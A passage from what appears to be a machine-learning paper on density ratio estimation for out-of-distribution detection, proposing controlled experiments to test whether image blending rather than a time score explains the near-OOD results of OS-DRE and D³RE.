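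OS-DRE and D³RE nevertheless did well on near-OOD images. One possible reason, unrelated to any gap between the distributions, is that blending makes individual images much harder to memorize. Pairing 50,000 ID images with 300,000 reference images gives 15 billion possible blends, so training rarely repeats one. If this is the main benefit, a classifier trained on blended images might also get it, without a time score.

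A controlled test could train the same network in three ways:

- as a binary classifier on ID and reference images
- as a multi-class classifier with blends as extra classes
- with OS-DRE's time score and no logistic loss

The binary classifier, the multi-class classifier and OS-DRE each need one evaluation per image and have almost the same number of parameters. A test should compare them with the same images, noise, number of weight updates and tuning effort, and should give the multi-class classifier and OS-DRE the same blends. If the multi-class classifier did as well as OS-DRE, the blends would explain the result rather than the time score. If the binary classifier also did as well, the blends would be unnecessary.

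Repeating the test with a larger and larger share of ID images in the reference would show whether a gap matters, because an advantage that comes from bridging a gap should shrink as that share grows.

One could also build a task on photographs where the true ratio is known. Suppose the ID set is 90% animals and 10% vehicles, the reference set is 50% of each, and both sets are drawn at random from the same CIFAR-10 classes. Every animal then has a true ratio of 1.8 and every vehicle 0.2, and the KL divergence is only 0.37 nats. If intermediate distributions still gave more accurate ratios on new images, bridging a large gap could not explain the improvement.
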